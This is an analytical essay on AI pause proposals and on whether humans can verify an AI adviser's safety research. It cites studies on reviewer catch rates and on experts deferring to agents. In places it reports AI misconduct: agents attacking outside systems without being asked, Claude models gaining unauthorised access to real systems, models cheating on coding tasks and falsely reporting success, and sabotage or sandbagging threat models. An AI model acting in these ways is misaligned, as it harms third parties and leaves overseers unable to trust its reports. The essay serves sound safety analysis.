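The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this reasoning. He supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but opposes a campaign to get companies and their staff to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their most dangerous system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects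 that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for supremacy, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up because AI is dangerous.

Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. The pseudonymous CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). Greenblatt had a longer lead in mind when he guessed that Plan C would have a 90% chance of success after a good start.

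How likely others are to wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company puts the risk of disaster at 20% if it builds now, 5% if everyone waits, and 30% if it waits and a careless rival goes first. Let q be the chance that the others wait too. Waiting is the safer choice if

5q + 30(1 − q) < 20,

which means that q has to be above 40%.

The company could make its pause conditional, though. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. In the invented example, a company that resumed after losing some of its lead might face a risk of 22% instead of 30%. The pause would then be worthwhile if the chance of others following was above about 12%. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause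 was working, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (So8res) is unsure whether it can be right to build superintelligence on the grounds that you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Leading companies are a large part of each other's circumstances, so they can't treat the race as something that merely happens to them.

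### What company leaders have offered

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, said that such tools don't yet exist and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*.

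Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two would be extremely useful with today's models.

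Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed him within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was probably a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

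Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks dared it to do. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule doesn't cover safety research, so safety researchers can consult each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can.

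In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop the process. He calculates that 14-day waiting periods would add only 84 days in total, far less than the year or two Amodei wants. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which over six generations comes to 360 to 540 days, close to his target. The true delay would probably be shorter, since companies could keep using their older models for capability research while they waited.

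In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Making a pause hold

Rivals need a way to know that a company has slowed down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators Anthropic planned to embed have started work, and that OpenAI has made the same commitment. On 29 September, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but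 the company would first have to make that promise.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise projects that don't slow down would overtake them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that a US slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If the US led by six months, and Chinese progress fell to 60% of its usual speed when American progress stopped, US companies could pause for ten months before China caught up. Nobody knows the real percentage, and the paper acknowledges that its proposals are the product of about a week's work. The idea has been called a "Cold War tactic" in China, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

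Aguirre would rely less on promises. Only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could track computing power through the supply chain and cap how much anyone uses to train or run a model. Controls built into the chips would help enforce the caps, which would have to fall over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties Aguirre describes would face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it.

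The most sweeping AI bill in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the official summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

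In that summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition covers two of Aguirre's properties, generality and intelligence, but leaves out autonomy. Read literally, the act could outlaw both a contained adviser that never acts on its own and the successor it was advising on.

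Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it isn't law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By the end of November, Lotz was reporting that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

### Who pays for the time

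A company that uses a contained adviser spends perhaps weeks or months on checking before each new model. It gives up part of its lead and some revenue, while the whole world shares the risk that the checks miss something. Deference takes the least time once the preparations are over, but if it goes wrong, the public may never be able to correct it. Building only from verified parts would take much longer, perhaps 13 years with much lower profits, and depends on an agreement that ARIA no longer expects to be reached in time.

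Aguirre's proposal has no end date, because people would wait until they could guarantee safety. AI companies and their investors would lose money. The delay would also harm some people who are ill now. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

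A fairly small reduction in risk could justify a year's delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would have prevented half of those deaths, so a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. But the calculation assumes that waiting a year would make the next system safer, which is the point people disagree about.

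### What would favour waiting

A company can stop training new models and still use its current one for safety research. Irving's pause allows this, and Aguirre's scheme would too if people kept control of the work. The conflict is mainly over whether to build the next model before anyone can show that it is safe.

The case for waiting is stronger if rivals are willing to stop and can verify that others have stopped, if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, or if researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. Evidence that the adviser's safety recommendations often look right but later turn out wrong would also favor waiting, since going ahead would mean relying on that advice.

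Going ahead with AI help looks better if a careless competitor is only weeks behind and won't stop, or could train a dangerous model without anyone noticing. It would also look better if people could reliably check the adviser's safety work and that work was advancing faster than capabilities. A company might have a reason to build a somewhat stronger model if its present one could contribute nothing more to safety, but a company that already wanted to go ahead would easily believe its model had reached that limit.

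Most of these facts are hard to establish from outside. A leading company could announce a conditional pause to see which rivals are willing to stop, but it would lose some of its lead by doing so.

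## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

The company's staff might not recognise a bad argument about whether the successor is safe, especially if a capable model wrote it. If they can't, asking the AI for advice gains them little, however well they contain it.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to Clymer

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, asked Josh Clymer what would justify people in trusting an AI to supply good alignment arguments if they can't tell which arguments are good.

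Training usually works because somebody can test the model's answers. A person who can recognise correct solutions can reward a model for producing them, and the model may become far better than the person at finding them. Without a reliable test, training rewards whatever the judges like.

Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research whose 2020 forecasts for the arrival of very powerful AI centred on about 2050. Suppose it wanted an AI that would say so if this view were groundless and people held it mainly out of conformity. It can train the AI only on its own writing. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges give the prize to somebody who argues that AI is even less risky than they thought. An AI that learns from those judges will learn to reassure them. Other commenters thought this unfair to Open Philanthropy, since 2050 was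 the middle of a very wide range, but the argument applies to any panel with a shared blind spot. Yudkowsky said his own institute would face the same problem.

Clymer agreed that training a model to say what people want to hear wouldn't work. He first proposed that developers work in small steps, starting with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher (his example was Yudkowsky) doing three months of work. Copies of that AI would build and check one that can do six months of work, and so on up to decades. Nobody in the chain would have to judge work far beyond their own, and faithful copies of a careful researcher would watch for accumulating errors.

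One commenter objected that many problems don't divide like this because each step depends on the one before, so many people working for three months each can't generally replace one person working for six. The commenter added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this experiment years earlier and it had failed. Yudkowsky compared the chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. He also doubted that anyone could train even the first imitation without making something dangerous.

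Clymer then said the chain was only an illustration, and probably a very inefficient one. He expects developers instead to train models mostly on tasks with checkable answers and add some training on harder-to-check tasks at the end. They would teach a model how careful people revise their opinions, rather than the developers' current opinions about alignment, and watch how it responds to new evidence. If it revises its opinions as well as the most reasonable people do, and isn't faking, he would expect its conclusions to be about as good as the ones those people would reach with much more time to think.

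This is a better answer than the first. People can often judge how someone reasons without being able to judge the conclusion, which is roughly how patients choose a doctor. But a doctor has other patients, and they either recover or don't. An alignment adviser's record would come mostly from questions whose answers people already know, so Clymer's plan needs good judgement on those questions to carry over to the others. (Carlsmith would have AIs do the easier-to-check experimental research first, partly so that it can help with the rest.)

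Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought developers would struggle to improve such a model by trial and error, because if they trained it until the signs of deceptive reasoning disappeared, they mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the reasoning or just the signs. Clymer agreed that this is tricky and calls for some paranoia, but he thought developers could make progress with careful experiments.

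Another objection is that an honest AI may still lack the skill to do its job well. A kind and well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy may do great harm, even if the kindness is real. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that a model is as skilled as top human experts. That is fair, but one of those skills is judging whether a successor is safe, and the experts have no known correct answers to check those judgments against.

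### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues develop a similar worry in more detail, deliberately leaving out scheming. In their scenario, the models do what training taught them to do and the research looks compelling, but its conclusions are wrong and no one realizes it.

People have misjudged hard questions in every science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because experiments kept exposing it. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this, because they might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only when a misaligned AI is released.

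That applies to human research too. The paper's abstract gives four reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch. The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. As an invented example, suppose a model's work contains 100 errors and reviewers would spot 80 of them. Training then removes 76 of those 80, leaving 24 errors in total. The work has improved, but it looks nearly flawless to reviewers because they can spot only four of the remaining errors. Their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 17%.

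Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. This would be easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model could tell that it is being tested from details that no reviewer would check.

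The third reason is that a solution for superhuman AI might rest on arguments people can't follow, perhaps because it uses concepts they don't have. In that case more time and more reviewers wouldn't help.

The last is that AI agents tend to be wrong together, because they share weights, training data and training methods. In Kanke's study of research agents, one of the papers the agents read had an appendix arguing that its method was correct. Four of the models, from two companies, each worked on the paper once alone and once as a team, and in all eight cases the first experiment they wrote down was the same check of that argument. The check may well have been a good one, but a manager who saw eight agents recommend it would have learned less than from eight independent recommendations.

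In the body of the paper, Bowkis and colleagues add a fifth reason, the volume of work. More research contains more errors in total, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them.

These are mostly arguments about what could happen. The paper cites tests from early 2026 in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught those cases, and the paper says such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Research done by AI also has an advantage over research done by humans, since staff can have an agent repeat a whole study many times with one assumption changed, which they can't do with a colleague.

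### How sound results add up to a wrong answer

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, the company would still have to combine the papers into one judgement about the successor. The earlier example of ten papers with the same unstated assumption showed how far off that judgement can be. The company could allow for the assumption if it knew about it, but finding it is hard.

Results can depend on one another because the same model produced them, the same people reviewed them, or everyone used the same methods and concepts. Checking the papers two at a time won't always reveal this. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A set of experiments can be linked in the same way, so that every pair looks unrelated but the whole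 set contains less evidence than it seems to.

The links can also change. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't influence its own training. If the successor learns to do so, that assumption becomes false and all of those papers fail at once, without anyone having made a new mistake.

Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most wouldn't avoid the problem, because the company would be trusting the kind of judgement it can't check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more testable method, in which one agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new results and another tries to predict the original findings from them. People could read the short version, and the accuracy of the predictions would give some idea of how much it left out. Even if the summary is faithful to the research, the research might still be wrong.

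### A thousand decisions

The advisory strategy needs human review to work many times over. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions on an AI's advice, 1% of the recommendations are seriously flawed, and reviewers catch 90% of the flaws. Each decision then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of letting a serious flaw through. If the decisions are independent, the chance that no flaw gets through is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

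If reviewers catch 99% of the flaws, the chance rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Cutting the share of flawed recommendations from 1% to 0.1%, with reviewers still catching 90% of the flaws, gives the same result.

Adding a second reviewer as good as the first raises the catch rate from 90% to 99% only if the second catches 90% of what the first misses. If they have similar training, or both rely on the same model to explain the proposal, the second might catch only half. Together they would then catch 95%, and the chance of a clean record would be 61%. If their blind spots are identical, the second review adds nothing and the chance stays at 37%.

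Correlation between the flaws themselves can make reviewers more likely to catch all of them. Suppose exactly ten of the 1,000 recommendations are flawed. If reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each flaw, they catch all ten about 35% of the time. If all ten flaws instead come from one mistaken assumption, and reviewers have a 90% chance of recognizing it every time and a 10% chance of never recognizing it, they catch all ten 90% of the time.

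The average number of missed flaws is still one, even though the odds sound much better. Instead of probably making one or a few isolated mistakes, the company now has a 10% chance of making the same mistake ten times. An isolated mistake often conflicts with the rest of the company's work, so someone may notice it, whereas ten matching mistakes seem to confirm each other.

Telling good advice from bad matters most when the company can't undo a decision. Most decisions in a research programme are about which experiment to run next, and a bad choice wastes a few days. But if one of a thousand decisions is to train a dangerous successor, the harm could be irreversible even if the advice is good on average.

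### How good the models' research judgement is

Clymer's plan relies on models whose judgement stays reliable where there is no clean test. Several 2026 studies measured something close to this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test described an experiment, a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, and the model read the results and planned the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours of computing time. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

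Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. That estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues got a very different result a few months earlier in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

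The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, declared the ideas false, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

The difference between the two studies could be partly due to models improving by October. That can't be the only reason, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 as well. On those problems, its efficiency was already 0.84 times that of the best human experts. The same model could nearly match experts when it had a score to improve, but fail badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

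Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the score on four of their problems, telling the model only that a hidden test existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, the drop might be due to chance. The human experts always had the score, and they might have done worse without it too.

In the transcripts, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A model that mistakes noise for a real improvement will sometimes recommend a training method that did well only by chance, and staff who read only the recommendation won't be able to tell.

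Kanke's study falls between the two designs. The agents chose their own questions but set a numerical threshold for each result in advance. As described earlier, they didn't show that they could pick their best experiment. They also forecast whether each result would pass its threshold. As far as Kanke could measure, these forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the list of experiments. So there is no sign that reading the code and searching the literature improved the agents' forecasts.

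The thresholds were a weak guide to success. In one case, four groups of agents tested the same idea, and the AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three groups had required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth had required 8 and failed. A manager who saw only "passed" or "failed" would have thought the evidence was mixed.

The grading also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn used a score, and Kanke used other AI models. In the open-ended study, the authors did the grading knowing that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample, but nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

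Asking how to reach a measurable target in training is a lot like the questions on which models now beat experts, but asking whether the company's evidence about the successor is good enough is more like the open-ended projects. Models may quickly get better at those too, but it will be harder to tell when they have.

In the open-ended study, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. In this case at least, AI was much better at criticising research than at doing it, and people could have acted on the criticism.

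### How well people judge research

Most of these comparisons use human judgement as the standard, and it is not very reliable either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. Before they discussed the proposals, two sets of researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected by chance.

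After researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were substantive, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. When Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, they had 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance.

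A single model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been close in quality, which would make low agreement less alarming. But even high agreement would not show that these researchers were right, since they might share an assumption that makes them favour the wrong proposals, as Yudkowsky's imagined judges do.

*SciΠvot* (2026) uses a different standard, the judgement of a senior researcher who corrected the plan of a real project. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who didn't know the projects read the records and chose between the corrected plan and an alternative. They could ask an AI assistant to explain the material. They picked the corrected plan in 182 of 248 cases (73%). They would get the same score if they recognised the better plan 47% of the time and guessed the rest.

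If reviewers caught only 73% of serious flaws, the chance of missing none over the thousand decisions would be about 7%. The 90% catch rate in that example may therefore be too high for questions of this kind, although choosing between two plans differs from spotting a flaw in one.

### Experts who follow the agent

Reviewers might also adopt the adviser's view and believe it was their own. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this on 50 professional analysts. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended either expanding or ending the service.

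The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its side had been assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time, so the coin flip changed an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points.

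Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The effect on that recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, it would take a lot of flexible analysis to produce 86% where chance gives 50%.

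None of the analysts' choices was wrong, since both options were defensible every time. Analysts with an agent left most of the judgement calls to it, but that doesn't mean they should have worked alone, because they made far fewer plain mistakes. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

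That may be worthwhile for a single analysis, but it looks worse when many teams use the same model. If an analyst follows the agent on 86% of four independent choices, the analyst will side with it on all four about 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Several committees could therefore reach the same conclusion about a successor because they had consulted the same model, and an outsider would count this as agreement among experts. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the best case for each side.

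Reviewing the finished report wouldn't necessarily reveal any of this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data to answer the same question. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched the beliefs they had been given. Yet a majority of human experts approved 78% of the reports, and an AI reviewer approved 86%. Each report analysed the data in a reasonable way, and the reviewers couldn't see the other analyses the agent could have chosen. Miao and colleagues therefore propose running many agents and recording how much their answers vary. A company could likewise ask for twenty analyses of its question about the successor and check how often the conclusion changes.

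Experience may protect experts from bad advice less than they expect. The science writer Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recounts an older experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on their professional judgement. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Requarth adds that nobody has followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see how their thinking changes over time. The analysts in the farm study worked with their AI agent for about an hour. Staff who ask a model for advice every day for a year might learn its tendencies and correct for them, or they might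 stop noticing its influence.

### Where a proof settles the matter

Mathematicians can avoid much of this problem when a proof is written as code that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with such code.

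For those roughly 325 papers, a trusted checker can establish that the proof is valid. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what the original problem meant, but this is usually a much smaller job than following the proof. The other 400 or so need human readers, or someone to write the code. Three withdrawals in a day amount to 0.4% of the papers, which is weak evidence of the true error rate because a day is hardly enough time to read a few of them carefully.

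Even with this advantage, mathematicians may struggle to keep up. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's mathematics projects, predicts "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. The essay argues that most sciences have a harder version of this problem, because AI has made ideas easy to produce while laboratory tests remain slow.

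Laboratory tests can show whether advice is good. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates using his own expertise, and a Google DeepMind agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked and two of the agent's did. This is only one case, and Google DeepMind chose to report it, but it illustrates why an expert's opinion of an AI's advice can be a poor substitute for testing it.

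A company deciding about a successor model has no equivalent of the dish for the question it most wants to answer. It can test the model in many situations where failure would be harmless, but then has to judge what the results mean for situations where failure would do harm. OpenAI could also withdraw three papers within a day without much harm, but withdrawing a safety assessment may be much harder once the company has acted on it.

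### Testing the people who review

A company can at least measure how good its reviewers are. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research suggest giving the people in charge some deliberately flawed proposals and seeing how many they reject.

Suppose a company mixes 20 such proposals in with the ordinary ones over several months, and reviewers reject 18. The best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Over the thousand decisions, the chance of a clean record would be 4% at the low end of that range and nearly 90% at the high end. To show with reasonable confidence that they catch at least 99% of flaws, reviewers would have to reject about 300 flawed proposals in a row. The company should also count how many sound proposals they turn down, since reviewers who rejected everything would catch every flaw.

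Whoever plants a flaw has to know about it, so the test only covers mistakes that somebody at the company can think of, however many proposals it includes. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody there would recognise. Their suggestions for research point to a partial remedy, which is to test reviewers on problems that specialists can judge but the reviewers can't, or on completed projects whose outcomes the reviewers haven't seen. Somebody then knows the right answer, while the reviewers find the advice about as hard to judge as they would a superhuman adviser's.

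The company would learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If reviewers miss a quarter of the flaws that their own colleagues planted, they will probably do worse with flaws that nobody planted, and the company would have good reason not to rely on their approval of a successor. If they catch nearly all the planted flaws, the company would know that they read the proposals carefully, but not how well they would catch an error that none of them has imagined.

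## Whether the adviser is aligned enough, and how anyone would know

When reviewers can't catch bad advice, the company relies on the model not to give it. Some bad advice will be honest mistakes, which even a perfectly aligned model makes. The rest depends on the model's alignment, and "mostly aligned" could describe a model that is safe to consult or one that fails whenever the answer matters.

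### How rare the failures must be, and where they fall

Suppose the company expects to ask its adviser about 20 decisions that it couldn't undo, and wants at most a 1% chance that harmful advice affects any of them. Without any review, the adviser can give harmful advice on at most about one such question in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need to see it answer about 6,000 test questions without a failure. If reviewers caught 90% of the harmful advice, the adviser could fail on about one question in 200, and about 600 test questions without a failure would be enough.

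Nobody has 600 questions with known answers about successor models, so the company would have to test the model mostly on other work. That is fine if failures occur at random. Suppose the model misbehaves on one in every 10,000 tasks, or 100 times in a million. If those failures are random, the chance that they include any of the 20 big decisions is about 0.2%. If the model misbehaves mainly when a lot is at stake, they could include all 20. Tests on ordinary tasks would give the same score in both cases.

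The failure rate one calculates from Anthropic's recent incidents depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to do anything similar. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, a rate of one in 47,000.

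The rate was much higher in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two investigations didn't necessarily count the same things, and 43 runs is a small sample. Still, a company that knew only the one-in-120-million figure would have badly misjudged what to expect in that test.

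It isn't clear which of these rates applies to an adviser. A contained adviser has no internet access to abuse, and questions about a successor don't resemble security exercises. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to two alignment failures, recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning. The second is directly relevant to an adviser. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and may have interpreted evidence to the contrary in a way that let them keep believing it. An adviser that explained away inconvenient evidence about a successor could do harm without access to anything.

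The instructions also contributed to the four incidents. The evaluators had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, so a model with accurate instructions might have behaved better. A model can also look better in tests than it is, if it recognises that it is being tested. The company therefore has to judge how closely the test resembles the real job.

### "Very low", then "low"

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how dangerous its models' misalignment is overall. The first under its current policy, the February *Risk Report* (2026), focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean an AI exploiting its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Its example was a model that alters the results of AI safety research,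 whether inadvertently or because it is pursuing dangerous goals.

That is very close to the danger of a bad adviser. Two of the eight pathways Anthropic examined involve undermining safety research. In one, a model deliberately does slightly worse than it could across many tasks, and in the other it interferes with particular projects. Another pathway is manipulating decisions inside major governments. Anthropic prioritized versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 4% to 6%.

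Anthropic also said it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, much as senior staff do, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Since then the company has moved some way from the first set of conditions towards the second. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% in August.

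METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found some of the supporting claims weak. It based this agreement partly on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers models up to mid-July and renames the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a fairly critical commentary, adds that the company's argument on its own terms led to "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of the argument.

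The two ratings don't cover quite the same thing. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. According to Mowshowitz, the August threat model leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the rating went up even though the definition became narrower. This matters to a company deciding whether to trust its adviser's research, because "low" no longer covers one of the main ways research goes wrong.

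### How the August argument works

Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances (context-dependent). For each type,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

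Mowshowitz objects that this is only accounting, since nobody can measure the quantities. The accounting still helps show which claims the rating depends on. To use invented numbers, if there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, it would do 100 units of harm, and safeguards would stop half of that harm, then the risk is 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 units.

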